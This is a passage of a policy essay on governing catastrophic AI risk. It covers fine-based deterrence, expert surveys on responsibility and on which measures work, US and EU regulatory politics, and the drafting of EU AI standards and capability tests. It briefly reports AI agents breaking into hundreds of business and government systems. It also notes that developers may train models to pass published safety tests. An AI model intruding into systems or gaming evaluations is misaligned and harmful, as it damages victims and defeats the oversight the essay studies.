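Saeri and colleagues say that the panel's estimates are consistent with this account, because the chance of catastrophe stayed high even with pragmatic mitigations. This is only weak support, since the experts would have given similar estimates if they thought developers were willing to act but the available safeguards didn't work very well. The experts' comments are better evidence, because several named race pressures and the advantage of moving first as causes of the most severe risks.

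### When a fine is large enough

The simplest remedy is to make skipping the safeguard cost more than it earns. If a company cares only about its average profit, breaking a rule pays when:

gain from skipping > chance of detection × penalty

If a developer has an annual turnover of $40 billion and the law caps fines at 3% of turnover, as the EU's AI Act generally does for developers of general-purpose models, the largest possible fine is $1.2 billion. If the regulator has a one-in-four chance of detecting a violation, the expected fine is at most $300 million (0.25 × $1.2 billion).

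That cancels the $300 million advantage in the table, so the developer has no financial reason to prefer either choice. If skipping were worth $600 million, the regulator would have to catch half of all violations. If it were worth more than $1.2 billion, no fine under the cap would deter the developer, even if the regulator caught every violation.

The deterrent is probably smaller than $300 million. Regulators don't always impose the maximum, and an average fine of half the cap would reduce the figure to $150 million. Investigations and appeals also delay payment. If the company pays four years later and can earn 10% a year on the money in the meantime, an expected fine of $300 million costs it about $205 million in today's terms.

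In this calculation, doubling the chance of detection has the same effect as doubling the fine. A legislature that won't raise the cap on fines can get the same result by paying for more inspectors, as long as there are violations left to find. Standards bodies can't fine anyone, but they matter too, because it's much easier to prove that a company left out a test that a published standard describes in detail than to prove that it broke a general duty to take reasonable care.

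The calculation leaves out several things, including that victims might sue, which would add to the cost of skipping the safeguard. But Tran (2026) argues in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that liability law is a poor deterrent for AI. Claimants must usually show who was at fault and how the fault led to their injury, which is difficult when the system is opaque and several companies built and deployed it. Even a victim who can point to a specific false statement may give up. Tran describes an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT falsely implicated him in a bribery scandal, but the claim did not go ahead. Some reforms would help claimants by having courts presume that the AI system was defective unless the company proves otherwise.

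Possible damage to a company's reputation can also deter violations, though only if the public finds out about them. An order to withdraw a model may deter the company more than a fine or bad publicity. If a model earns $10 billion a year, a three-month ban costs $2.5 billion in sales, more than twice the maximum fine in the example. Many companies also obey the law without calculating whether it pays, because their managers or staff think they should. For these reasons, an expected fine of $300 million might deter a violation worth considerably more.

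Liability doesn't solve the problem of very large harms. A company with assets of $200 billion can't pay for $1 trillion of damage. Once it is bankrupt, further damage costs its owners nothing, so they have no financial reason to prevent it. Tran points out that nuclear accidents raise the same problem, and that governments often have to cover losses that exceed private insurance. This helps to compensate victims but may do little to prevent the accident. For harms on this scale, a regulator needs powers it can use before an AI system is released, such as requiring tests or withholding approval.

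### Responsibility shared by many

When several actors share responsibility, the deployer or the regulator may catch a danger that the developer misses. Engineers call this defence in depth. Saeri and colleagues warn that sharing responsibility can also create an "accountability sink", in which none of the actors ends up responsible.

The panel's arguments about who should be responsible each have some force, but together they would give every company a respectable reason to say that someone else is responsible. On discrimination, one expert wanted to hold users more responsible than the developers of general-purpose models, arguing that if knife manufacturers carried more of the responsibility for knife crime than the people who commit it, they would make only blunt, useless knives. Another pointed to cloud providers, because they decide which bias checks to offer and what to charge for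 them. On privacy, an expert with experience as a deployer put the main responsibility on deployers, because they choose what data to collect and how long to keep it. On security, another expert called it "wrong-headed" to hold model developers responsible.

Governance actors can also shift responsibility to one another. A regulator can say it relied on the published standard, and the committee that wrote it can say the standard was voluntary and enforcement was the regulator's job. An agency without the money to test models has a fair excuse, but somebody must then ask the legislature why it didn't provide the money.

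Saeri and colleagues conclude that developers and governance actors should keep primary responsibility, and that everyone else should add layers of protection. They acknowledge that their data can't show how best to hold each actor to account. A law can at least reduce buck-passing by giving a named agency a specific task and requiring it to report on what it has done. Gardner's idea of responsibility is useful here because deciding who must explain a decision is often easier than dividing up the blame for a disaster.

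### When developers and regulators weaken together

Defence in depth works best when the layers fail for different reasons. Suppose a developer's own checks miss one dangerous model in five, and so do the regulator's. If the failures are unrelated, both miss only one in 25. If the same pressure causes both failures, the two together could miss as many as one in five, in which case the second check adds nothing.

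Saeri and colleagues fear that competition gives developers reason to cut precautions and to lobby for weaker rules or offer self-regulation instead. Under business as usual, the experts put the chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics and from governance failure at between 14% and 17% each. One panellist rated governance actors highly vulnerable to competitive dynamics, writing that a change in the political climate can alter the priorities of a body such as CAISI, and that the race encourages developers to lobby for deregulation or to set their own standards, which others end up following. Another thought that companies that undermine regulation should bear far more of the responsibility.

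Governments may be competing too, and a government that wants its own developers to win has a reason to regulate them leniently. This weakens the claim that governance actors can defuse a race.

But weak precautions by developers can also make regulators stronger, though only after harm has occurred, because a serious accident at one company may lead to stricter rules for all of them. The panellist who proposed the mutual thought that developers would work to avoid an "AI Three Mile Island" for that reason. The survey can't show which effect is larger, because the experts rated competition and governance failure separately and nobody asked them how one affects the other.

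## Which measures experts think would work, and which they think will happen

The 272 experts rated who should deal with AI risks, but not which laws or standards would help. Other researchers have asked smaller groups that question, and the answers seem to conflict. Most specialists in one survey thought independent audits of AI models would reduce several serious risks, but experts in a survey by the American research institute RAND placed mandatory audits among the least promising measures.

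### What RAND's panel preferred

Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, asked 24 US-based experts in AI technology and policy to assess which of 11 categories of legal and policy measure would make a catastrophe less likely. Their examples of catastrophic risks were cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. The experts answered in three online Delphi rounds in January and February 2025, and RAND published the study in March 2026.

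The panel considered the desirability and feasibility of most of the categories uncertain, and by the end it had become more sceptical that most of them were feasible. As ways to change developers' incentives, it rated rewards for finding and disclosing risks and voluntary safety standards highest, and mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors lowest. The experts also thought the federal government unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures within five to ten years of early 2025.

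The panel ranked voluntary standards near the top and mandatory ones near the bottom, even though both can contain the same requirements. Its doubts were probably more about making standards mandatory than about what they require. On this view, an American standards body can be useful now, while an American regulator would have to wait years for the powers it needs.

Incentives to find and disclose risks usually involve researchers from outside the company. A researcher tries to make a model do something dangerous, such as explain how to grow a pathogen. If the attempt succeeds, the researcher reports the flaw privately to the company, allows an agreed period to fix it, and then publishes. Security specialists call this coordinated vulnerability disclosure and have long used it for ordinary software. Under a bug bounty, the company also pays for each valid report. Realistic tests of dangerous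 abilities may break the company's terms of use, so a legal safe harbour protects researchers who follow the rules from being sued.

Romanosky and colleagues think that well-designed disclosure programmes and safe harbours could fix some shortcomings of existing approaches in the near term. A company can set up much of this without waiting for Congress. But its promise not to sue researchers doesn't bind prosecutors, so researchers would still take some legal risk unless the law changed too.

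Disclosure also helps most when somebody can fix the flaw. In the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), the computer scientist Stephen Casper distinguishes between closed-weight models, where the developer controls all access, and open-weight models, which anyone can download. A developer can protect a closed model with safety training, filters and monitoring of users, and Casper thinks that using all of these can make the model very secure, though not perfectly so. Open-weight models are hard to safeguard. If a researcher finds a dangerous flaw in one, the developer can fix the next version but can't recall the copies people already have.

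Voluntary standards do little to stop a developer from skipping a safeguard that would drive away customers. They can still help a company that wants to be careful but doesn't know which tests to run, or one whose customers ask for proof of compliance. According to ThinkTankWeekly's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (2026), an unofficial summary of the RAND report, voluntary standards could also become a basis for later mandatory ones. Companies would try out the tests first, and a legislature could then require the ones that worked.

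The same summary gives average effectiveness scores of 3.3 for AI developers, 3.0 for users without malicious intent and 2.3 for malicious users. It doesn't state the scale, so the order is more informative than the numbers. The order is unsurprising, since neither safety standards nor the threat of a fine will deter someone planning mass murder. Yet the 272 experts ranked AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks among the most severe risks. If law does little to deter attackers, it has to work mainly through developers, who decide what their models will help people do.

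ThinkTankWeekly differs on two points from RAND's own account, which deserves more weight. It says the panel had 16 experts, while RAND says 24. It also says they rated nearly all the categories as desirable, while RAND reports that the desirability of most was uncertain. Sixteen might be the number who finished all three rounds, which would mean a third of the panel dropped out.

Dropouts could help explain why the panel became more sceptical, if mostly optimists left. The experts may also have persuaded one another, or reacted to the news. Donald Trump became president on 20 January 2025 and revoked his predecessor's main executive order on AI the same day. Anyone answering in February knew more about the new government's intentions than at the start of the year.

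### What specialists think would reduce the risk

In a 2024 survey, 76 specialists judged how well 27 measures would reduce four systemic risks that the EU's AI Act covers: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The specialists worked on AI safety or on one of those four subjects.

Depending on the risk, 62% to 87% of the experts agreed that third-party audits, in which someone outside the company examines a model before its release, would be effective. The experts also rated pre-release risk assessments and reports of safety incidents highly for all four risks.

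At least 91% of the specialists considered each of the 27 measures technically feasible, but the format of the question made a high figure likely. Respondents could mark a measure as not technically feasible, and apparently everyone who didn't do so was counted as thinking it feasible. The figure may therefore include people who had never considered how to carry out the measure.

Technical feasibility is also an easy standard to meet. A government could technically inspect every restaurant in its country once a week, but none does, because of the cost and the number of inspectors needed. Similarly, a specialist may know that outsiders can test a model for dangerous abilities but not know whether a parliament would pay for the tests or a developer would agree to them.

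Several respondents doubted that governments should do the auditing themselves. Someone might hold that view because private firms can hire better engineers, or because they don't trust officials with a model's secrets. An expert can favour independent audits but oppose having the government conduct them or require them by law. RAND's panel assessed mandatory audits, so its low opinion of them doesn't contradict the specialists' belief that audits reduce risk.

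The two groups had similar views on disclosure. The specialists favoured incident reports, and the incentives that ranked highest at RAND serve a similar purpose, since both reveal dangers that a company might prefer to keep quiet. A bounty pays an outsider to find a flaw before it does damage, while the company files an incident report after something has gone wrong.

People who work on AI safety supported audits before either of these surveys. In spring 2023, researchers asked 92 people from leading AI laboratories, universities and civil society how far they agreed with 50 statements about what the laboratories should do. Of the 51 who replied, 98% agreed at least somewhat that laboratories should use third-party audits. The same share supported risk assessments before release, tests for dangerous capabilities, limits on how people may use a model, and red teaming, in which testers attack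 a system to find its weaknesses.

On average, though, the respondents agreed with all 50 statements. They didn't have to choose between the measures or say who should pay for them, so their answers would be little help to a government that could afford only five and had to decide which. The statements also described what laboratories should do, and a person may think a company ought to commission an audit without wanting the state to require it.

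### What European experts expect from enforcement

*Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) surveyed European experts in mid-2024, as the EU was completing the AI Act. Its main finding was that the success of AI regulation in Europe will depend more on how authorities implement and enforce the law than on its scope or technical details.

They used a Policy Delphi, which sets out the range of opinions and the reasons behind them, whereas a classic Delphi pushes a panel towards a shared answer. A Policy Delphi suits questions with no single correct answer, such as whether a country should involve more citizens in decisions about AI. Because the researchers weren't trying to produce agreement, the agreement they found on enforcement is a little more convincing.

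In April 2024 the study invited 203 people from universities, think tanks, industry, the European Commission and the European Parliament. Of these, 22 answered the first round. The second round was open to new experts, and 19 people answered it, 12 who had answered the first and seven who were new. In all, 29 people took part, or 14% of those invited.

Ojanen and colleagues also left out much of the standard Delphi method. The second round had different questions from the first, so panellists couldn't revise their earlier answers, and they saw only some general findings from the first round. The study therefore can't show whether discussion changed anyone's mind, but it also put less pressure on dissenters to join the majority.

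In the first round, the experts scored several statements about the future from 1 to 5, once for likelihood and once for desirability. One statement was that the EU would set up new ways for the public to take part in AI governance, such as citizen panels. The experts tended to find greater citizen participation desirable but less probable, a difference that Ojanen and colleagues call a desirability-probability gap.

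Ojanen and colleagues conclude that lasting regulation depends more on whether authorities have the resources to apply the law, and remain committed to doing so, than on technology-neutral drafting or regulatory sandboxes. Legislators often write technology-neutral laws, which regulate what a technology does instead of naming techniques that may soon be obsolete. They may also provide for sandboxes, in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision. If nobody checks whether developers comply, even a well-drafted duty to control dangerous capabilities achieves little.

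Commitment can fade after a law has passed. Ojanen and colleagues point to the Digital Omnibus, a package of deregulatory changes, as a sign that geopolitical competition was already weakening the EU's resolve. The European Commission proposed the package in 2025, more than a year after the panel gave its answers, and the EU has since adopted it.

The percentages are based on very few people. In the second round, "high" consensus required more than 80% of answers to fall on the same side of the scale, which meant at least 16 of the 19 respondents. "Low" consensus required only 12. Two respondents in the first round and one in the second came from industry, so the study provides little evidence of what companies would accept, which a regulator that depends on developers' cooperation would want to know.

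The panel also did not focus mainly on catastrophes. When asked about risks to democratic societies, 12 of the 22 first-round respondents (55%) were especially concerned about the concentration of power, ten (46%) about disinformation and nine (41%) about discrimination by algorithms. Only four (18%) expected the risks from AI to be extreme within two decades. Several wrote that they worried more about harm to society in the near and medium term than about a threat to human existence. Their advice on enforcement probably applies to graver risks too, because a regulator needs staff and political support whatever rules it enforces. But they might have wanted stricter rules if they had been thinking of engineered pandemics.

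### Why the surveys seem to disagree

The table sets these surveys beside the 272-expert study.

| Survey | What the experts judged | Panel | When they answered | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey on laboratory practices | What leading AI laboratories should do | 51 people from laboratories, universities and civil society | Spring 2023 | 98% supported third-party audits; average agreement with all 50 statements |
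| Survey on systemic risks | Which of 27 measures would reduce four risks, and whether they are technically feasible | 76 specialists | 2024 | 62–87% thought third-party audits effective; at least 91% considered each measure feasible |
| Ojanen and colleagues | Which AI policies are important, desirable and probable in Europe | 29 European experts, 12 of them in both rounds | Mid-2024 | Enforcement matters more than the law's scope; desirable policies are often improbable |
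| Romanosky and colleagues | Which of 11 categories of law and policy are promising in the United States | 24 US experts | January–February 2025 | Disclosure incentives and voluntary standards most promising; mandatory measures least |
| Saeri and colleagues | How severe 24 risks are, and who is responsible for addressing them | 272 experts from 37 countries | September–November 2025 | Developers and governance actors highly responsible for most risks |

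Much of the disagreement disappears when the questions are considered separately. A person could agree with the majority in every one of these surveys without contradiction, believing that governments ought to prevent AI catastrophes, that compulsory audits would help, that auditors know how to do them, and that the US Congress won't require them.

The word "promising" can hide the difference between a measure that works well and one that is likely to happen. Suppose a country faces a 10% chance of catastrophe. A law requiring audits would cut this to 6%, but has only a 5% chance of passing. A voluntary disclosure programme would cut it only to 9%, but has a 60% chance of going ahead. The expected benefit of each is its effect multiplied by its chance of adoption:

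audit law: 4 percentage points × 0.05 = 0.2 points

disclosure programme: 1 percentage point × 0.60 = 0.6 points

The disclosure programme looks three times as promising, although the audit law would do four times as much good if it passed. The ranking reverses once the law's chance of passing exceeds 15%, even if the audits are no more effective. These numbers are invented, and RAND's experts may not have reasoned this way, but the example shows how a panel could rank a powerful measure low because of politics alone.

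The usefulness of such a ranking depends on the reader. A charity with money for one project should care a great deal about what Congress is likely to do, but a member of Congress should care much less, because the low chance of passage partly reflects how members are expected to vote. If legislators reject a law because experts predict they will, the forecast comes true without anyone having considered whether the law is good.

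This explanation doesn't account for all of the disagreement. RAND's panel doubted whether compulsory measures were desirable as well as whether they were feasible, so some members may have thought them a bad idea even if Congress would pass them. That is a reasonable view, because a compulsory audit based on poor tests could give the public false confidence, and a fixed standard could make companies spend money on outdated risks. The specialists who supported audits mostly judged whether audits reduce risk, and may not have considered these drawbacks.

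The experts' answers also depend on the political system they had in mind. The Europeans were discussing a law the EU was about to have, so they concentrated on enforcement, while the Americans were discussing laws that didn't exist, in a country whose new president opposed them. RAND's result is a poor guide to what Europe will do, or to what the United States might do under another government.

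MIT's account of the 272-expert study by Saeri and colleagues presents voluntary action by developers as insufficient without rules and enforcement. RAND's Romanosky and colleagues instead advise decision-makers to concentrate on the more promising measures that don't need the federal government. Both can be right, because if competition makes voluntary safeguards too weak and Congress won't require stronger ones, the voluntary ones may still be all that is available for several years. The 272 experts also expected pragmatic mitigations to help, which is a reason to take modest measures seriously.

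None of the panels was a random sample of experts, and most were small. Each person made up about 4% of the RAND panel, so inviting two or three different people could have changed the order of categories with similar scores. The gap between the top and bottom of the list is more reliable than the exact order in between.

The panels weren't fully independent of one another either. Elie Alhajjar, one of the RAND study's three authors, is also an author on the 272-expert study, though not in its core team. One shared author is no reason to distrust either result. But a limited number of people study catastrophic AI risk, and because Delphi panels are anonymous, readers can't tell how many people answered more than one of these surveys. When two panels agree, some of the same opinions may have been counted twice.

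### What has changed since early 2025

The RAND panel's forecast about the federal government has held up so far. By October 2026, Congress had passed no comprehensive law on catastrophic AI risk. This is weak confirmation, because less than two years of the five-to-ten-year forecast period have passed. Several events have also changed the conditions under which the experts made their judgment.

RAND expected the states to make more progress, and they have been active. In *Mapping AI Policy*, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) count more than 1,200 state AI bills in 2025, nearly twice as many as the year before. Almost 150 of them became law. Persuasion's *The Case for AI Regulation* puts the number of laws at 73, in 27 states. The totals may differ because "AI legislation" is a loose term. Curl and Rozenshtein complain that the media use it for everything from deepfakes to biased decision-making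 and rogue AI systems. Neither total shows how many of the laws would help prevent a catastrophe, since laws on deepfakes, for example, may do nothing to make a biological attack less likely.

State action also faces more federal resistance than it did when the panel answered. In December 2025 Trump issued an executive order against what he called "excessive state regulation" of AI. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but it can direct federal agencies to oppose it, and legislatures may hesitate to pass bills they will have to defend in court. According to Persuasion, AI companies have also funded political campaign groups to block state laws. The states have not given up, but the route that RAND's experts thought more open than Congress has become harder.

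According to TechTarget, the Trump administration has meanwhile issued an executive order on government access to advanced AI models before their release, after reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview could find and exploit software vulnerabilities at unprecedented speed. Access under the order is voluntary, which fits the panel's expectation that voluntary measures would have better prospects than compulsory ones. But the order also suggests that a single alarming model can prompt a government that opposes regulation to act.

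The Harvard Gazette reports that in 2026, agents built by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into hundreds of systems belonging to American and Australian businesses and public bodies. In September, OpenAI announced that it would pause training of its most advanced models over safety concerns. Casper thinks recent events have done much to provoke a reckoning among policymakers and the public. RAND's experts made their estimates before these events, so they probably underestimated how likely Congress would be to accept the less controversial measures.

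OpenAI's pause can be read as support for the panel's interest in voluntary action, because the company stopped valuable work without a law requiring it to. But it stopped only after serious incidents, and it can resume the work whenever it chooses.

Public opinion seems to favour regulation. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin cites polling in which four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, wanted the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. But people who support rules in general may not support a particular bill, and those who are worried about AI may still vote on other issues.

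The larger obstacle is the president's veto. A bill usually needs 60 votes in the Senate to get past a filibuster, which lets a minority block a vote. Overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House of Representatives. Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and wants stronger regulation, thinks an AI bill could probably get 60 votes, but that a veto would be hard to overcome without weakening the rules substantially.

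He sees better prospects for narrower measures. Congress might require companies to secure their models' weights against theft before they train more powerful models. There are less clear signs that a veto-proof majority might also support whistleblower protection, mandatory incident reports to Congress, and "kill switches" for shutting systems down. Incident reports and whistleblower protection would both help reveal dangers, and measures of that kind did best with RAND's panel. They may also be the easiest to make mandatory. If so, the panel divided promising voluntary measures from unpromising mandatory ones too sharply.

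Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026), also at RAND, looked at what can happen without legislation in *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*. They interviewed people in business and civil society and observed five tabletop exercises, in which participants act out how they would respond to an imagined crisis. They argue that governments alone are unlikely to manage the risks in time, because private companies do most of the advanced research and progress is faster than rulemaking. They think businesses and civil society groups can sometimes make up for what governments fail to do. The study supports the RAND panel's advice but isn't an independent test of it, because it comes from the same institute and also relies largely on people's judgment.

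A disaster could improve the chances of compulsory measures much faster than a campaign could. Casper and his co-authors at Harvard's Belfer Center studied terrorist attacks that involve AI and cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Such an attack would fall far below the 272-expert study's threshold for catastrophe, but it could make politicians willing to pass laws they would reject today. The Belfer researchers wrote their paper as a "pre-mortem", an analysis of a failure before it happens, partly to help governments make better-informed decisions after an attack and prevent a second one. Audits and mandatory standards that have little chance now are worth preparing for the same reason. Working out in advance what an auditor should test, and who should pay, takes little effort, and legislators who have to do it in the weeks after an attack are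 likely to do it badly.

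## How standards are written and how they gain legal force

Auditors can't start work until someone decides what they should test. JTC 21, the joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, decides much of this in Europe. In May 2023, the European Commission asked for standards to support its AI Act, and the first of them, EN 18286, took legal effect in October 2026.

### One standard from request to publication

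EN 18286 describes a quality management system, meaning the policies, job assignments, records and checks a company uses to make sure it meets its obligations. In the October 2025 draft, whose opening pages appear in CEN's catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), "quality" means compliance with every AI Act requirement that applies to the company.

EN 18286 is a harmonised standard, which means that CEN and CENELEC wrote it at the Commission's request and that following it can count as evidence of obeying the law. A working group of experts writes the draft. CEN's members, the national standards organisations of 34 countries, then comment and vote on it in a stage called the enquiry. The working group revises the text and the members vote again. If they approve it, every member, including those outside the EU such as Britain and Türkiye, must publish it unaltered as a national standard.

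According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then checks whether the standard accurately reflects the law. If so, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

| Date | Step for EN 18286 |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests standards for the planned AI Act |
| June 2024 | The EU adopts the Act |
| 30 April 2025 | The Commission's original deadline passes |
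| 30 October 2025 | The draft goes to national members for the enquiry |
| 11 June 2026 | The final vote closes |
| July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC publish the standard |
| 14 October 2026 | The Commission's citation takes effect |

The process took about 41 months, and the national members had no draft to vote on for the first 29. The enquiry began seven weeks late, and CEN's *prEN 18286*, an earlier version of the catalogue entry, forecast publication for 31 January 2027. The members then moved faster than expected, and the standard came out six months ahead of that forecast. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) gives the date of the citation.

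This pace is not unusually slow, since ISO says a standard normally takes about three years from proposal to publication. But AI developers release new models much more often. OpenAI's GPT-4 was two months old when the Commission made its request. By the time the draft reached the national members, OpenAI had released GPT-4o, o1, o3 and GPT-5, about one major model every seven months.

A standard that specified tests for GPT-4 would have been out of date before anyone voted on it. EN 18286 largely avoids this problem because it covers how a company is run. Its clauses on staff competence, record-keeping and reporting serious incidents would apply to almost any model. But because it is so general, a company can follow it without learning what level of danger is unacceptable.

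### Why the European standards were late

The European Commission sent its request a year before the Act was final, so the committee was writing standards for a law that was still changing. The Commission later had to revise the request to match the adopted text, according to its *Draft standardisation request for the AI Act*.

The subject was also new to product-standards committees, because the AI Act protects fundamental rights as well as safety. The draft of EN 18286, for example, has an annex on consulting the people whose rights a system might affect. Engineers can measure how hot a toaster gets and agree on a limit, but it's much harder to turn a right to equal treatment into a requirement that two inspectors would apply in the same way. The result also had to be accepted by 34 national organisations.

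In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called exceptional measures. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a small drafting group of experts already active in JTC 21 that would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The aim was to have the standards available by the fourth quarter of 2026. A month later, at JTC 21's meeting in Copenhagen, the Commission pressed members to deliver the "long-overdue standards", according to CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*.

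The measures also cut the number of stages before publication. The law firm CMS reports that several committee members thought this could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. Their concern is reasonable. A small group can settle a text quickly, but people it left out may object later, when the Commission reviews the standard or a company challenges it in court. But companies also can't prepare for requirements until they are written. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025), which draws on interviews with 23 European organisations that develop AI, including the French model developer Mistral, describes harmonised standards as the "cornerstone" of efficient compliance with the Act.

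Outsiders have also found the process hard to follow. Teresa Anjinho, the EU's ombudswoman, investigates complaints about EU institutions. In November 2026 she asked the Commission to be more open about how these standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The complaint that prompted her inquiry also concerned the range of experts on the committee.

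### How the delay helped to postpone the law

The AI Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were mostly due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026 an amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for systems that are high-risk because of their use. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, it moved the date from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

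The law's preamble twice gives late standards as a reason for postponing the original August date. Without the standards, companies would have faced higher costs than legislators had expected. CEN and CENELEC published one of the late standards, EN 18286, days before that date, and the Commission cited it ten weeks later.

Late standards were only one cause. The preamble also cites EU countries' slowness in setting up the authorities that would enforce the rules. The Act allowed the Commission to write its own technical requirements, known as common specifications, if the committees failed to deliver, but those were late too. The missing standards would also have been a convenient excuse for a government that already wanted to relax the rules under the geopolitical pressure that Ojanen and colleagues described. But without the standards, even a government committed to the original date would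 have struggled to explain what companies had to do.

A legislature that leaves the technical detail to a voluntary committee gives that committee considerable influence over when the law starts. Companies that don't want to comply benefit from each month that the argument continues.

The postponement did not apply to the Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models, which are the duties most relevant to catastrophic risk. The Commission's request to JTC 21 concerns high-risk systems, so even if every standard had arrived on time, the standards would have done little to address the dangers of the most advanced models. The EU relies on a code of practice for those models.

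### What the main documents require

The four documents in the table are all voluntary.

| Document | Status in December 2026 | Main requirements | Main omission on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | International standard, published in December 2023 | A management system for AI, with risk and impact assessments | No tests for dangerous capabilities |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | US guidance from 2023, with a supplement on generative AI from 2024 | Processes to govern, map, measure and manage risk | No level of acceptable risk |
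| EN 18286 | European standard, cited in October 2026 | A quality management system for the AI Act | Written mainly for high-risk systems, not general-purpose models |
| General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, safety and security chapter | EU code, published in July 2025 | Assessment and control of systemic risks, with reports to the AI Office | Developers set their own risk thresholds |

ISO/IEC 42001 lets a company choose its own criteria for judging risk, and an independent certifier can check whether the company follows its own system. A developer could in principle hold a certificate and release a model that helps people grow pathogens, as long as it had assessed the risk by its own criteria and recorded the decision. *EN 18286 and EU AI Act webinar* (2026), a presentation by BSI, the British standards organisation, points out that ISO/IEC 42001 also has no equivalent of the compliance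 strategy that the AI Act requires.

NIST's framework deals with catastrophe more directly. It recommends that when catastrophic risks are present, a company stop developing and deploying the system until it can manage them. The 2024 supplement suggests preparing a plan for such a halt. But NIST lets each company decide how much risk to tolerate. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, add that neither document has a clear template for how a frontier developer should govern itself and report risks. They want the next version to make companies record which trade-offs they accept and why.

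JTC 21 is also writing a risk management standard, prEN 18228, which was still a working draft when EN 18286 went to the national members in October 2025. The committee aims to finish the delayed standards by the end of December 2026.

The Code of Practice is the only one of the four written for general-purpose models that could do harm on a very large scale. Its safety and security chapter has ten commitments. A developer that signs must write a framework for handling "systemic" risks, test its models, put safeguards in place, protect the models' weights and report serious incidents. The developer must consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. For each risk, it defines tiers based mainly on what a model can do and decides which tiers are acceptable.

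According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), Commitment 8 of the code requires a developer to assign four jobs within the company: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. For example, a board committee might oversee the risk of biological misuse, while the head of research owns it, a risk officer monitors it and an internal auditor checks the others. Assigning these jobs should make it harder for everyone to assume that someone else is watching the risk. The company must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power.

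The Commission published that analysis, with a checklist, in October 2026, 15 months after the Code came out, because the wording on the four jobs needed clarifying. Developers will probably need more help deciding when a model is too dangerous to release, which is a harder question than how to assign those jobs.

### Why dangerous capabilities are hard to measure

A standard with a pass mark needs a defensible threshold and a test that gives the same result in different laboratories. Experts dispute both the thresholds and the tests for dangerous capabilities.

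Two laboratories can get different results for the same model by chance alone. Suppose a model fails the test if it completes at least half of 50 dangerous tasks. A model with a true success rate of 45% should pass, but it would complete 25 or more tasks about 28% of the time. With 1,000 tasks, it would fail less than once in 1,000 tests. But expert-written biology tasks are expensive, and few laboratories could produce 1,000 good ones.

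Differences in method matter even more. If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, a laboratory that allows one attempt will report a success rate of 5%, while one that allows 20 attempts and counts any success will report 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). Both figures are correct. Testers also differ in how they word their questions, which tools they let the model use, and how long they let it work. A standard could specify all of these conditions, but a real attacker won't keep to them.

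It's also difficult to show that a model can't do something. If a model fails all 100 attempts, its true success rate could still be almost 3%, and at that rate another 100 attempts would probably include at least one success. Better prompts might raise the rate. Kierans and colleagues cite research suggesting that tests may be unable to establish an upper limit on a model's capabilities.

Developers may train their models to pass a published test, and readers would learn a good deal about building a weapon from a detailed test of whether a model can help build one. Testers can keep the questions secret, but then other laboratories can't easily check the results.

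Even a repeatable test needs a defensible threshold. The AI Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. Anyone with the training records can check this number. But it doesn't measure what the model can do, and better training methods can produce a more capable model with less computing. The Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, such as its benchmark results. Kierans and colleagues complained in 2025 that nobody had defined how to determine high-impact capabilities in practice.

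A capability threshold is more relevant but harder to justify. Someone has to estimate how much a model with a given score raises the chance of an attack, and there have been too few attacks to base that estimate on past cases. Society then has to decide how large an increase it will accept, which is mostly a matter of values.

Aviation regulators expect catastrophic failures of an aircraft system to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours, which is roughly 114,000 years of continuous flying. No one can test software for that long, so under DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, manufacturers provide evidence of how they specified, wrote and checked the program. This works fairly well because engineers know what the software is meant to do and can trace each requirement to the code. Developers of general-purpose AI can't do the same, since a model may acquire abilities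 that nobody specified.

### Whether to write standards now

Ojanen and colleagues draw on a dilemma described by the technology scholar David Collingridge. People can't easily predict a technology's risks until it is widely used, and by then it is hard to control. There is a case for waiting, because a standard written now might test for the wrong danger, and a case for acting now, because companies might have built their businesses on unsafe practices by the time a standard is written in ten years.

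Those who would act now can point to other dangerous industries. Kierans and colleagues describe one group of commentators who think the company-wide controls used in those industries would suit frontier AI with only minor changes. A second group is more cautious, based on trials. Rismani and colleagues applied methods that engineers use to find hazards in aircraft and medical devices to machine-learning systems. The methods revealed hazards, but companies would also have to keep monitoring the systems after release. Kierans and colleagues side with a third group, which would choose tools separately for each kind of harm, for example by borrowing from finance to address deliberate misuse.

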